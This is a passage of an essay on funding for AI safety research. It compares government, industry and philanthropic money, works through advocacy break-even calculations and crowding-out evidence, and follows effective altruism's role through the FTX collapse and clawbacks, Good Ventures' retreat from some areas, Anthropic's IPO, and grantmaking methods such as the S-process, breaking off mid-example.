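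Little happened for years, and in 2014 *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* still described MIRI, which lived mostly on charitable gifts, as the most important source of money for the general problem. Its author, whose own research was supported by a pension, called for public funding again. McGinnis repeated his proposal in Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. The US National Science Foundation, which relies on peer review as his plan did, began its safety programme thirteen years after his original essay. The programme resembles his plan, but there is no sign that he inspired it.

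### The case for industry

AI companies have the unreleased models, the computing power and many of the best researchers. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any university. It also seems fair that the companies creating a risk should pay to reduce it.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (October 2023), Bengio, Hinton and other leading researchers called on large technology companies and public funding bodies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The paper, which *Science* published in May 2024, also suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist. McGinnis's doubt applies to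 both, since the funder must be able to describe what it wants.

No big company or government appears to have adopted the one-third figure. Companies mostly do not disclose their safety spending, so outsiders could not check whether they met it. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had made a narrower pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Newer proposals also call for a minimum share, but usually of computing power, because outsiders can measure that more easily than budgets.

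Within a company, extra computing for safety has to be taken from other uses. Gan models a developer that gives 50% of its computing to making models more capable, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, as a scenario rather than an estimate. That chance falls to 51% if customers give up services worth about two months' average use and the company puts most of the freed computing into safety early. If the initial chance is 25%, the same changes reduce it to 14%.

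Taking the computing from capability research instead would delay the finished system, which also harms customers. Which source does less harm depends largely on how much computing already goes to research. Gan finds that taking it from capability research does less harm once that research uses more than about 64% of computing. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that the computing should come from capability research. A third of that 73% would be about 24% of the company's computing, nearly five times the 5% that the model assumes for safety.

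The most serious objection to relying on industry is that companies would choose the research, and a fixed share would not solve this. Managers could meet the target with work that improves the product and keep unwelcome results private. A levy on companies, spent by an independent body, would avoid much of this problem. Compulsory insurance might also help, because companies that jointly owned their insurer would share the cost of research that reduced claims. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concedes that insurers would not pay for speculative methods with no bearing on existing products.

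### The case for philanthropy

Donors can act within days and back ideas that most experts find strange. They funded AI safety when governments and companies gave it almost nothing, which is probably the best evidence in favour of philanthropy. Donors also don't need to earn a return, so they can fund the work that falls between sB and B.

Philanthropists have limited money, and nobody elected them. A more awkward objection is that their donations may let governments and companies avoid paying. If philanthropists pay to make AI safe, companies keep the profits from a risky product while someone else covers part of the cost of the risk. An important question is therefore whether donors should fund research at all, or should try to make governments and companies pay for it.

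### Giving directly or paying for advocacy

Suppose a donor can spend a sum c on research, or on a campaign for a government programme worth G. Let q be the value of one programme dollar compared with one dollar given directly. It will often be below 1, because officials may choose less useful projects or count ordinary computer science as safety. If the campaign raises the programme's chance of happening by p, its expected value is p × q × G. The campaign does more good than direct giving when

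p > c ÷ (q × G)

In an invented example, a $1 million campaign seeks a $50 million programme, and each programme dollar is worth 40 cents of direct giving. To break even, the campaign must raise the programme's chance of happening by 1 ÷ (0.4 × 50), or 5 percentage points. If the chance was already 30%, the campaign must raise it to at least 35%. The same formula applies to persuading a company or another donor, though p depends on which audiences respond to persuasion.

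Delay makes advocacy less attractive. If research loses 20% of its value for each year it arrives late, money that takes four years to arrive keeps 41% of its value (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and a campaign's break-even chance of success rises to 12%. People who expect dangerous systems soon should therefore require a higher chance of success before supporting a campaign. Delay matters less if researchers already have more money than they can use well.

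American tax law adds to the cost of funding lobbying, because gifts to research charities are deductible while gifts to groups that can lobby without limit are not. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a 2026 essay on an effective altruism forum, gives the example of a donor with an income of $5 million. Giving $1 million to a research charity costs this donor $658,750 after tax, so giving $1 million to a lobbying group costs as much as giving about $1.52 million to research. This raises the break-even chance from 5% to 7.6%, before accounting for any delay.

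The essay still prefers advocacy because it is more neglected. It reports that eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, spent $310,000. The companies' figure presumably includes lobbying on subjects other than AI. The essay also understates existing support for policy work. It found three policy grants in Coefficient Giving's 2025 records, but a commenter named five more above $1 million.

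Most of the essay's argument is about laws requiring companies to use safety methods, not about money for research. For a campaign for such a law, G is the value of the law, which nobody can estimate well. Industry would probably also fight a binding law harder than a grant programme, so p may be lower.

Medicine offers some evidence on lobbying for research funding. *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded* (Thomas, 2012) reports that the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best used tax records, congressional hearings and agency budgets to compare American funding and advocacy for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. Each $1,000 spent on lobbying was associated with $25,000 more for research on the disease the following year, according to her paper as quoted by the patients' group #MEAction (2018). If lobbying caused the whole increase, and AI safety worked the same way, advocacy would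 be the better use of money whenever q was above 4%.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013) cautions that the data cannot separate cause from effect, since a promising field might well attract both lobbyists and grants. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015) found a more limited influence for rare diseases. Lobbying was associated with requests from Congress to study a particular disease, but those requests affected only special grant programmes, which make up less than a third of NIH grants. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* reports an effect of 3% to 15% of new spending on rare diseases, based on a study of 955 diseases between 1998 and 2008.

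Some of the gains may also have been other patients' losses. The Los Angeles Times article *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) reports that money moved towards diseases with strong lobbies and away from basic science that might have helped with many diseases. *Budget Battles* (Best, 2019) concluded that lobbying was rarely zero-sum and was most effective while the NIH budget was growing. An AI safety campaign might therefore do better when a government is expanding its science budget. In a year of cuts, G should include only the money that would not otherwise have gone to equally useful research.

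### Crowding out and crowding in

A new public programme can lead other funders to give less (crowding out) or more (crowding in). Economists have measured both effects, and their results depend heavily on whose money they study.

Public research money mostly seems to attract private research money. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines industries across rich countries and individual firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, the study uses predicted changes in defence research, which depend less on an industry's commercial prospects. A 10% rise in government funding led to a 5% to 6% rise in private funding. Private research also rose in the same industry abroad, so a country that pays for research does not keep all the benefit.

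*Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* estimates that an extra federal dollar for life sciences at US universities brings in 33 cents from other sources. The effect was larger at lower-ranked universities, perhaps because other funders take a federal grant as a sign that a little-known team is good.

Lanahan and colleagues looked at 3,460 science fields within 266 American universities. A 1% increase in federal money was associated with 0.47% more from industry, 0.41% more from nonprofits and 0.22% more from state and local governments. Each of these sources provides only 5% to 6% of the total, much less than the federal government, so the three increases add up to only about ten cents per federal dollar. Lanahan and colleagues do not claim that federal money caused the increases.

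Charitable donors respond less predictably to government funding. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017) pooled earlier studies and found that results varied greatly by method. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average, while in other data donations rose by 6 cents. One likely reason is that participants in an experiment can see exactly what the government gives, while ordinary donors may not notice.

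Research on more than 8,000 charities, reported by Pro Bono Australia, found that a $1,000 grant reduced other giving to the charity by $727, mainly because the charity then did less fundraising. A funder could limit this by requiring recipients to raise matching money. Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023) found that National Science Foundation grants at one large public university increased the number of private donations but reduced their average size.

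Private money can also displace public money. In 2004 the US government cut its defence research agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were giving more, according to Perlman, Staudt and their co-authors. The two kinds of money are poor substitutes for each other. NBER's *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes?* reports that a higher private share made companies more likely to own the resulting patents, while a higher federal share made researchers more likely to stay in academia or join technology startups. If AI safety research followed the same pattern, replacing public money with company money would leave less of the knowledge free for everyone to use.

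To include these effects in the advocacy formula, let x be the other AI safety funding lost for each new public dollar. If that money would have been as useful as the donor's own, the net value of a public dollar is q − x. If public money instead attracts other funding (crowding in), x is negative. The table uses the same $1 million campaign and $50 million programme, with q at 0.4.

| Assumption | Sum, in millions of dollars | Break-even chance |
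|---|---|---|
| No delay and no effect on other funders | 1 ÷ (50 × 0.40) | 5% |
| Other funders add 33 cents | 1 ÷ (50 × 0.73) | 2.7% |
| Other funders withdraw 20 cents | 1 ÷ (50 × 0.20) | 10% |
| They withdraw 20 cents, and the money takes four years | 1 ÷ (50 × 0.20 × 0.41) | 24% |
| Other funders withdraw 64 cents | Net value below zero | None |

None of these studies covered AI safety, where the donors are unusual. Most of the philanthropic money comes through Coefficient Giving, whose staff follow other funders closely. They are more like the well-informed participants in an experiment than the average donor, so a large public programme might well lead them to move money. But they would probably move much of it to other AI safety work that was still short of funds. Since x counts only money that leaves the field, a figure as high as 64 cents seems unlikely.

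In AI safety research, one funder's money has sometimes attracted another's, an effect called crowding in. Open Philanthropy added money to Musk's 2015 grant round and later contributed to the National Science Foundation's programme. These are only two cases, and both involve the same funder.

### Whether safety funding can backfire

Some critics fear that safety research speeds up AI development. A strong example is training on people's ratings, which researchers first developed as a safety technique but which also made chatbots better products. McGinnis's panels would have gone further, because they were meant to choose projects that advanced AI.

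Philanthropists give so little compared with what the large technology companies invest that their money can hardly be the problem. Even if every grant in 2025 had paid for work that companies would otherwise have done, and the companies had spent all the savings on more capable models, the acceleration would have been tiny. The waste would have been a more serious loss. Ideas are a bigger concern than money, because a single cheap discovery can spread to every developer, as the public-good argument predicts. Such spillovers also matter in Gan's model, where committing in advance to a fixed rule for safety computing has little downside unless safety work also advances capability.

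Another worry is that safety work makes companies look more responsible than they are. Delaney and colleagues expect a good safety reputation to help a company attract staff and customers. They also note that concern about large-scale risks was an important motive for founding OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which now lead the AI race. But wanting a good reputation can also lead a company to spend more on safety, so outside funding does the most harm when a company gets credit for safety without changing what it does.

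Funders can reduce both dangers by choosing work that companies have little reason to do, such as building model organisms or studying harm after a product's release. Such work is less likely to improve companies' products or make the companies look good, and they are less likely to pay for it themselves. AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it has goals its developers did not intend, is a harder case. Companies had published no papers on it by July 2024, so it looked neglected, and Coefficient Giving granted Redwood Research $36.6 million for work that included it. But if control succeeds, companies may be able to use models they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

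## Relying on effective altruism: the arguments and the test of the FTX collapse

There is an economic case for donors to fund work that companies and governments neglect. In AI safety, most of the money came from effective altruists or donors who took their advice, so relying on philanthropy has largely meant relying on one movement's money, ideas and reputation.

### What the movement has offered

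In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) writes that Open Philanthropy began supporting work on AI risk in 2015, when other grantmakers almost entirely neglected it. By the time ChatGPT made AI a political subject, many of Open Philanthropy's grantees had been working on the problem for years. One of them, the Center for AI Safety, published the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others contributed to the British government's AI Safety Summit that year. Berger thinks policymakers would have acted more slowly without this early support.

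He was assessing his own organisation, and donors outside the movement, such as Thiel and Musk, deserve some of the credit. But Musk soon moved on, while Open Philanthropy was still paying a decade later. That persistence is probably a better argument for the movement than its early start.

The movement's donors also plan over long periods. In early 2023 Open Philanthropy set its budget for reducing catastrophic risks partly by calculating what yearly spending would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years. Few legislatures or companies could plan research spending that way.

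The movement supplies people as well as money. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* lists grants to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and to BlueDot Impact for courses on the funder's priority causes. Another funder, the FTX Future Fund, paid up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer programme in machine learning and AI safety for as many as 100 students. That is about $4,900 per student, compared with the $250,000 a year that MIRI spent per research fellow in 2016.

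Donors in the movement can also act fast. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Future Fund usually approved regrantors' choices within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm. AI researchers could get money through the same process.

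A three-day check can catch obvious dangers and conflicts of interest, but reviewers can learn little from it about whether the research will be any good. The fund's staff thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantor. But they were assessing their own programme after four months, before most of the projects had produced anything.

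### Shared assumptions and social ties

Critics object to several of these features. One funder supplied nearly three-quarters of the listed philanthropic money in 2025, so a researcher whose ideas don't appeal to its staff has few other places to apply. Many researchers know their funders socially, as in the 2015 grant round. Regrantors made 60 of the Future Fund's first 76 AI grants, and the fund wanted them to draw on their own networks. People who depend on friends for their next grant may hesitate to criticize ideas those friends care about.

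In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors describe the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening. Very few people on this route would have reason to question its starting assumptions.

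The study describes one community in detail and deliberately leaves out others, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than economics or medicine, which also have prizes, career networks and funders who know the applicants. A community's culture also does not determine whether its claims about AI are true.

People inside the field share some of the worry. Interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), held between March 2023 and February 2024, included a question about the community's big mistakes. Opinions varied widely, but recurring answers included insularity and too little independent thought. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own institutions, and perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is review by strangers with no stake in the answer.

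Berger replies that grantees "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely catastrophe is and what to do about it. He points to one paper which found that language models could help people with little training to develop new pathogens, and to a report from the research organisation RAND which found that current models did not increase the risk. The second finding would not have pleased a funder that wanted only alarming results. But both teams were studying a danger that mattered to Open Philanthropy, so the example is better evidence that grantees can reach their own conclusions than that they can choose their own questions.

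Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres oppose building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, traces the people and texts behind seven overlapping sets of ideas whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI descends from Anglo-American eugenics, and that companies use talk of safety to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

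A history of ideas can explain why people find a goal attractive, but an idea's origins do not make it false. The acronym also groups people who want to build AGI with people who want to stop it. The argument about testing is stronger and does not depend on the history. Many safety researchers would accept at least part of it, since they also doubt that anyone can yet test very general systems adequately.

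### Influence in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It quoted critics who feared that the fellows would focus lawmakers on distant catastrophes and steer them towards licensing rules that suit the largest companies. Horizon replied that it did not direct the fellows' work. Berger later welcomed questions about Open Philanthropy's influence and wrote that it was trying to bring in other funders.

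In December 2023 Politico reported that large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific society. Outside money for congressional staff deserves scrutiny whoever provides it. But if only AI safety donors withdrew, lawmakers would depend more on advisers funded by the companies they might regulate.

Having fellows in the right offices does not guarantee influence. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published an AI roadmap that drew headlines for its focus on innovation. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points out that the roadmap also had a section on safeguarding against AI risks, and treats this as a sign that the safety community had some political weight. This is modest evidence of capture, since most of the roadmap was about other things.

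In October 2025 Sacks, the White House adviser, took the charge further by accusing Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favour it. The following month he used Weiss-Blatt's map to allege a funded "doomer" campaign. Opponents of strict AI laws had plenty of money too. In August 2025 backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund to oppose such laws, with more than $100 million. That is about a tenth of what Weiss-Blatt had traced to safety donors, but her total covers many years and includes research funding. The big technology companies spent a further $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

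Safety donors may still have influenced public opinion, but anyone who attributes that opinion to money has to explain why the richer side was persuading fewer people.

The name "effective altruism" has become a disadvantage. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, though many of the company's early staff came from the movement. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to the new millionaires at Anthropic because so many are effective altruists or sympathise with the movement. Researchers who accept the movement's grants can face the same hostility, even if they have never taken part in it themselves.

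### What the Future Fund promised to AI safety

Effective altruism lost its second-largest source of money when FTX collapsed in November 2022. In mid-2022 Forbes estimated the fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, at $24 billion. Fortune (2022) reported that his Future Fund opened in February with plans to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September the fund had awarded $160 million across all its causes.

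Beckstead and colleagues, who ran the fund, gave a breakdown up to June. In the table below, the AI figures for staff-led grants are the totals minus the other rows, so rounding may affect them.

| Route | All grants and investments | AI grants | Sum for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168, worth $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69, worth about $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
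| Led by the fund's own staff | 25, worth $73 million | 1 | About $4 million |
| **Total** | **262, worth $132 million** | **76** | **$20 million** |

AI received about 15% of the money. At that share, the Future Fund would have given AI between $15 million and $150 million under its first-year plan. It actually gave $20 million in about four months, a pace of $60 million a year. Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, had averaged somewhat less than $50 million a year in AI safety grants since 2017. The Future Fund was therefore on course to match or overtake it, although a new fund's first few months may be a poor guide to its later giving.

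Some of the AI money went to established researchers, including $1.5 million for a group working on alignment theory in Cornell University's mathematics department. Many recipients were individuals, including one who received $37,500 for AI safety research and another who received $42,600 for salary and computing. Across all causes, 119 of the 262 grants were below $50,000. People living on such grants usually have no reserves or other department to support them.

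### Lost grants and clawbacks

On 10 November 2022 the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Berger describes grantees who had made decisions based on promised money that never arrived. The collapse also affected grantees outside AI. The news organisation ProPublica, which had a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation, learned that the payments it expected in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold.

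Grantees who had already received their money could owe it to FTX's creditors, even if they had spent it as the donor wished. American bankruptcy law can allow a clawback, in which the people winding up an insolvent company recover gifts it made in the previous two years because it received nothing of equal value in return.

FTX's new managers pursued several organisations with links to AI safety:

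| Organisation | Sum from FTX | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | The managers asked a court in October 2023 for information about the money |
| Effective Ventures US, a legal home for several of the movement's projects | $22.5 million in 2022 | It agreed to repay the full amount |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Not given | It returned everything |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong | About $4 million | It offered much of its remaining assets, and the managers refused |

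The first case comes from PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*, and the third from *BERI returns all FTX funds*. Effective Ventures paid its settlement without using donations meant for particular projects, except money that had come from FTX, according to a statement quoted in *habryka's Quick takes*. Lightcone had spent or committed almost all of its grant when FTX collapsed. It ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter.

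FTX's managers collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *FTX examiner report*. That sum covers all of FTX's charitable gifts, so the AI safety part must be smaller. The managers started with the largest donations and concluded that recovering the smallest was not worth the legal costs. Even so, many people with grants below $50,000 received demand letters. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, so some of these recipients probably spent two years unsure whether they would have to repay money they had lived on.

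### Who filled the gap

Help came within days, mostly from within effective altruism. The nonprofit Nonlinear announced emergency funding on 13 November, and volunteers set up a job-matching service for affected grantees eight days later, as the links under *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* show. Open Philanthropy, which wrote that call for applications, had far more money than the others. It judged each applicant by its own standard, which it expected to raise, rather than automatically taking over FTX's commitments.

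Open Philanthropy's own available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. From November until around the end of the year, it paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and growing the movement, with exceptions for urgent cases.

To decide what it could still afford, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the grants it had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX's funders, and sorted them into tiers. Staff could now fund anything as good as the top four tiers, which held about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own past grants by value. A fifth tier, which qualified under certain conditions, brought the share to about 70%. The best guess was that 55% of its recent giving would have met the new standard. Researchers who had never taken FTX money therefore also faced a higher bar for funding.

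Yet the collapse also made each remaining dollar more useful. When it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy roughly assumes that the good funders do grows with the logarithm of total funding. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to total funding, so halving the total doubles that value. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, and the collapse cut its forecast of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. By this reasoning, the value of an extra dollar more than doubled.

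The formula assumes that funders pick the best projects first and that good projects survive until somebody can pay for them. Neither is certain after a sudden collapse. A researcher who has taken another job may not come back when a new grant programme opens, and Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to move fast. Berger writes that its grantmaking on catastrophic risks did not increase much in 2023, because it spent the year hiring. In 2024 it committed $168 million, more than the roughly $110 million a year that the two funders were heading for in 2022, although the categories differ. By this rough measure, the field took one to two years to replace the lost funding.

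### FTX's shares in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried and other FTX staff led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic in 2022. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that FTX's managers obtained approval for sale procedures that let them wait for the best moment to sell FTX's stake. Amazon had by then agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google up to $2 billion. In 2024 the managers sold the stake, then about 8% of the company, in two parts for around $1.3 billion. The proceeds went to FTX's customers and other creditors.

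They sold before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Later share issues would have reduced FTX's 8%, but even a 2% stake would then have been worth about $35 billion. Berger now describes the forecast of tens of billions from the Future Fund as very wrong. If FTX had survived, this investment alone might have made the forecast correct. But the gain would not have belonged to the movement, because FTX had invested its customers' deposits.

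### How much one collapse can prove

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes one thing and lets them observe the effects. The collapse of FTX was fairly close to one, because the fraud was unrelated to the quality of the AI safety research that FTX was funding.

The FTX collapse shows most clearly that a rich donor's promise is worth little until the money arrives, and that even money already paid may not be safe if the donor turns out to be insolvent. It also shows that the number of donors is a poor measure of how secure funding is. Bankman-Fried's fortune came from cryptocurrency and Moskovitz's mainly from Facebook, yet both shrank in the same year. Two donors who depend on the same stock market boom offer less protection than two whose money comes from unrelated sources.

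The collapse is much weaker evidence about long-term damage. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and interest in AI risk surged, so nobody can say how the field would have recovered otherwise. The Future Fund had also existed for less than nine months, so few organisations had grown to depend on it. If Good Ventures disappeared today, the losses would be much larger and no other funder of similar size could step in.

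The fund received over 1,700 applications to its open call and financed 69. A researcher with access to the reviewers' scores could compare how successful applicants and those who narrowly missed fared after the money stopped. This would show whether losing a grant leaves people worse off than never receiving one. The collapse did not test government or company funding, so the comparison would not show whether either is more stable.

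### When the main donor changes its mind

Good Ventures showed in 2024 that donors can leave a movement while they still have money to give. In March Berger announced that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views. He reminded readers that Open Philanthropy only recommends grants and does not ultimately control the couple's money.

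In June Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several small areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and would not by default expand into new causes. These included research on whether AI systems could have morally important experiences, the welfare of wild animals, and support for the rationalist community around LessWrong. The effective altruism label was by then hurting Moskovitz, the donor, who explained in public comments that each additional area gave critics something more to attack.

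Core technical safety research kept its funding, and Good Ventures later spent far more on it. But the withdrawal affected the field indirectly, because many researchers publish and debate early work on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Lightcone turned to public appeals and other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longview Philanthropy and partners including Macroscopic later offered grants for research on digital minds.

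This was a much milder test than the FTX collapse because the sums were small, nobody demanded money back, and other funders were willing to step in. But it showed a form of dependence that the FTX collapse could not. Open Philanthropy's staff had judged some of these areas worth funding, and recipients had done nothing to lose that support, yet they lost it because two people became less willing to defend their work in public. A controversial line of AI safety research could lose funding for the same reason.

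### Separating AI safety from the movement

The easiest way for funders to distance themselves from effective altruism is to change names, and several have tried it. Open Philanthropy stopped using "longtermism", the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, as the name of its portfolio and began to speak of global catastrophic risks. It later changed its own name, as did the Long-Term Future Fund. New names may help grantees who have to explain themselves to a civil servant or a university press office, but they do little against determined critics, who follow grant records.

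A more ambitious proposal is to recruit allies who share few of the movement's beliefs. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community focused on human extinction warned about AI before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. Parents worried about chatbots and workers worried about their jobs could supply votes that researchers lack. But they would also bring their own priorities, and a broad coalition might win a law on children's safety without increasing funding for interpretability research. The proposal is therefore more useful for politics than for paying researchers.

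Funding from outside effective altruism would address the main objection more directly. Universities, public agencies and donors from other traditions could fund safety research and send proposals to reviewers outside the movement. They would probably turn down some odd ideas that later proved important, as the early history of the field suggests, and they would take longer to decide. These drawbacks are a reason to keep the movement's funders as well, but a weak reason to let them stay dominant.

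A complete break with effective altruism would lose AI safety research both recruits and donors. The movement still attracts people who will work on a problem before it is respectable, and it has taught many of them to give away much of their income. Some of them now hold shares in Anthropic worth millions of dollars. Researchers can add independent reviewers and new funders without first driving away the old ones.

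### Anthropic and its former allies

The split between Anthropic and parts of the safety community has made the movement harder to treat as one bloc. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism.

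Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees when it went public on 19 November 2026. That day, over 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

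An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had wanted to make AI companies compete on safety and remained true to that vision. Anthropic had warned in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics think being a public company will test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success.

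Nolan's account of strains inside the company relies on three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. Former employees may be unusually critical, and Adler was describing his acquaintances, so neither source shows how common the hostility is. Some of the company's critics are less hostile than the protesters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, praises the company's governance and calls its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. He also doubts that the company's draft AI bill would be better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

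These quarrels are evidence against the idea of a single funded campaign. If safety advocates were simply helping Anthropic to win favourable rules, they would not be attacking its draft bill and picketing its offices. As Ahmed's account suggests, people with a common background have spread into companies, nonprofits and policy. But they have reached opposite conclusions about whether a careful company should build very powerful AI at all, which fits that account less well.

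The rift could also divide the field's funding. Anthropic's founders and staff are likely to become some of the largest donors to AI safety research, but some of the researchers they might support want the company to stop its most advanced work. A donor with Anthropic shares may still fund those critics, and some critics may refuse the money. Researchers who think Anthropic is the greatest danger will need other funders either way, because they cannot plan a long project around continued donations from people whose work they are trying to stop.

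## Evaluations of grants: how funders choose and what the money bought

An Anthropic employee who sells shares to fund AI safety still has to find researchers, judge their plans and decide how much to give each. Few donors do all of this themselves. Others rely on a foundation's staff, a panel of part-time evaluators or one trusted person with a modest budget. These methods lead to grants of very different sizes. Based on the totals and grant counts in *AI safety funder bulletin*, the average 2025 grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $42,000 on Manifund.

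### Investigation by staff

At Coefficient, one grantmaker takes charge of a proposal, questions the applicants and writes a recommendation for a more senior colleague. The grantmaker can also reshape the proposal, for instance by suggesting a bigger budget for its best part or tying later payments to progress.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened these investigations and cut steps from its approval process. It says a typical grant now needs one active sign-off besides the investigator's. Staff approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, 12 days after their first conversation about his planned institute. The institute will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

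The grants have also grown. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, is about 24 times what the whole field spent in 2016. Coefficient reasons that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

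A quick decision makes sense for a $50,000 grant, because a mistake loses little money and a long investigation might cost more than it saves. It is harder to defend for $10 million. Tsimerman's mathematical ability is not in doubt, but his record is little evidence of whether he can run an institute. Resolution presumably got a longer look, since a $160 million grant is unusual. But Resolution was new, so Coefficient had to judge it by its leader and its plan.

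Coefficient's staff also encourage their strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for computing and higher salaries. This probably helps groups that learned to be frugal when funding was scarce. But a grantmaker who has persuaded a grantee to adopt a bigger plan will find it hard to judge that plan impartially.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process (the "S" stands for "simulation"). According to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, funders agree on four to twelve evaluators, who read applications, meet several times and enter their judgements into a program. Funders make the final decisions.

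For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do as the applicant's total funding grows. The program then has the evaluators take turns giving a portion of the money to the applicant for whom, by their own curves, the next dollar would do the most good, counting what the others have already given.

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 to give out in slices of $100,000. The three applicants are a theory group, a training course and a testing lab. The table shows how much Ana and Ben value each slice, on a shared scale.

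| Applicant | Ana: 1st, 2nd, 3rd slice | Ben: 1st, 2nd, 3rd slice |
|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10, 8, 5 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Training course | 6, 3, 1 | 7, 5, 2 |
| Testing lab | 2, 1, 0 | 9, 6, 3 |

The program runs through six turns:

1. Ana gives to the theory group (10).
2. Ben gives to the testing lab (9).
3. Ana gives to the theory group again (8).
4. Ben gives to the training course (7), which he now values more than a second slice for the lab (6).
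5. Ana would have given the course its first slice (6), but Ben has already paid for that. A second slice is worth only 3 to her, so she gives the theory group its third (5).
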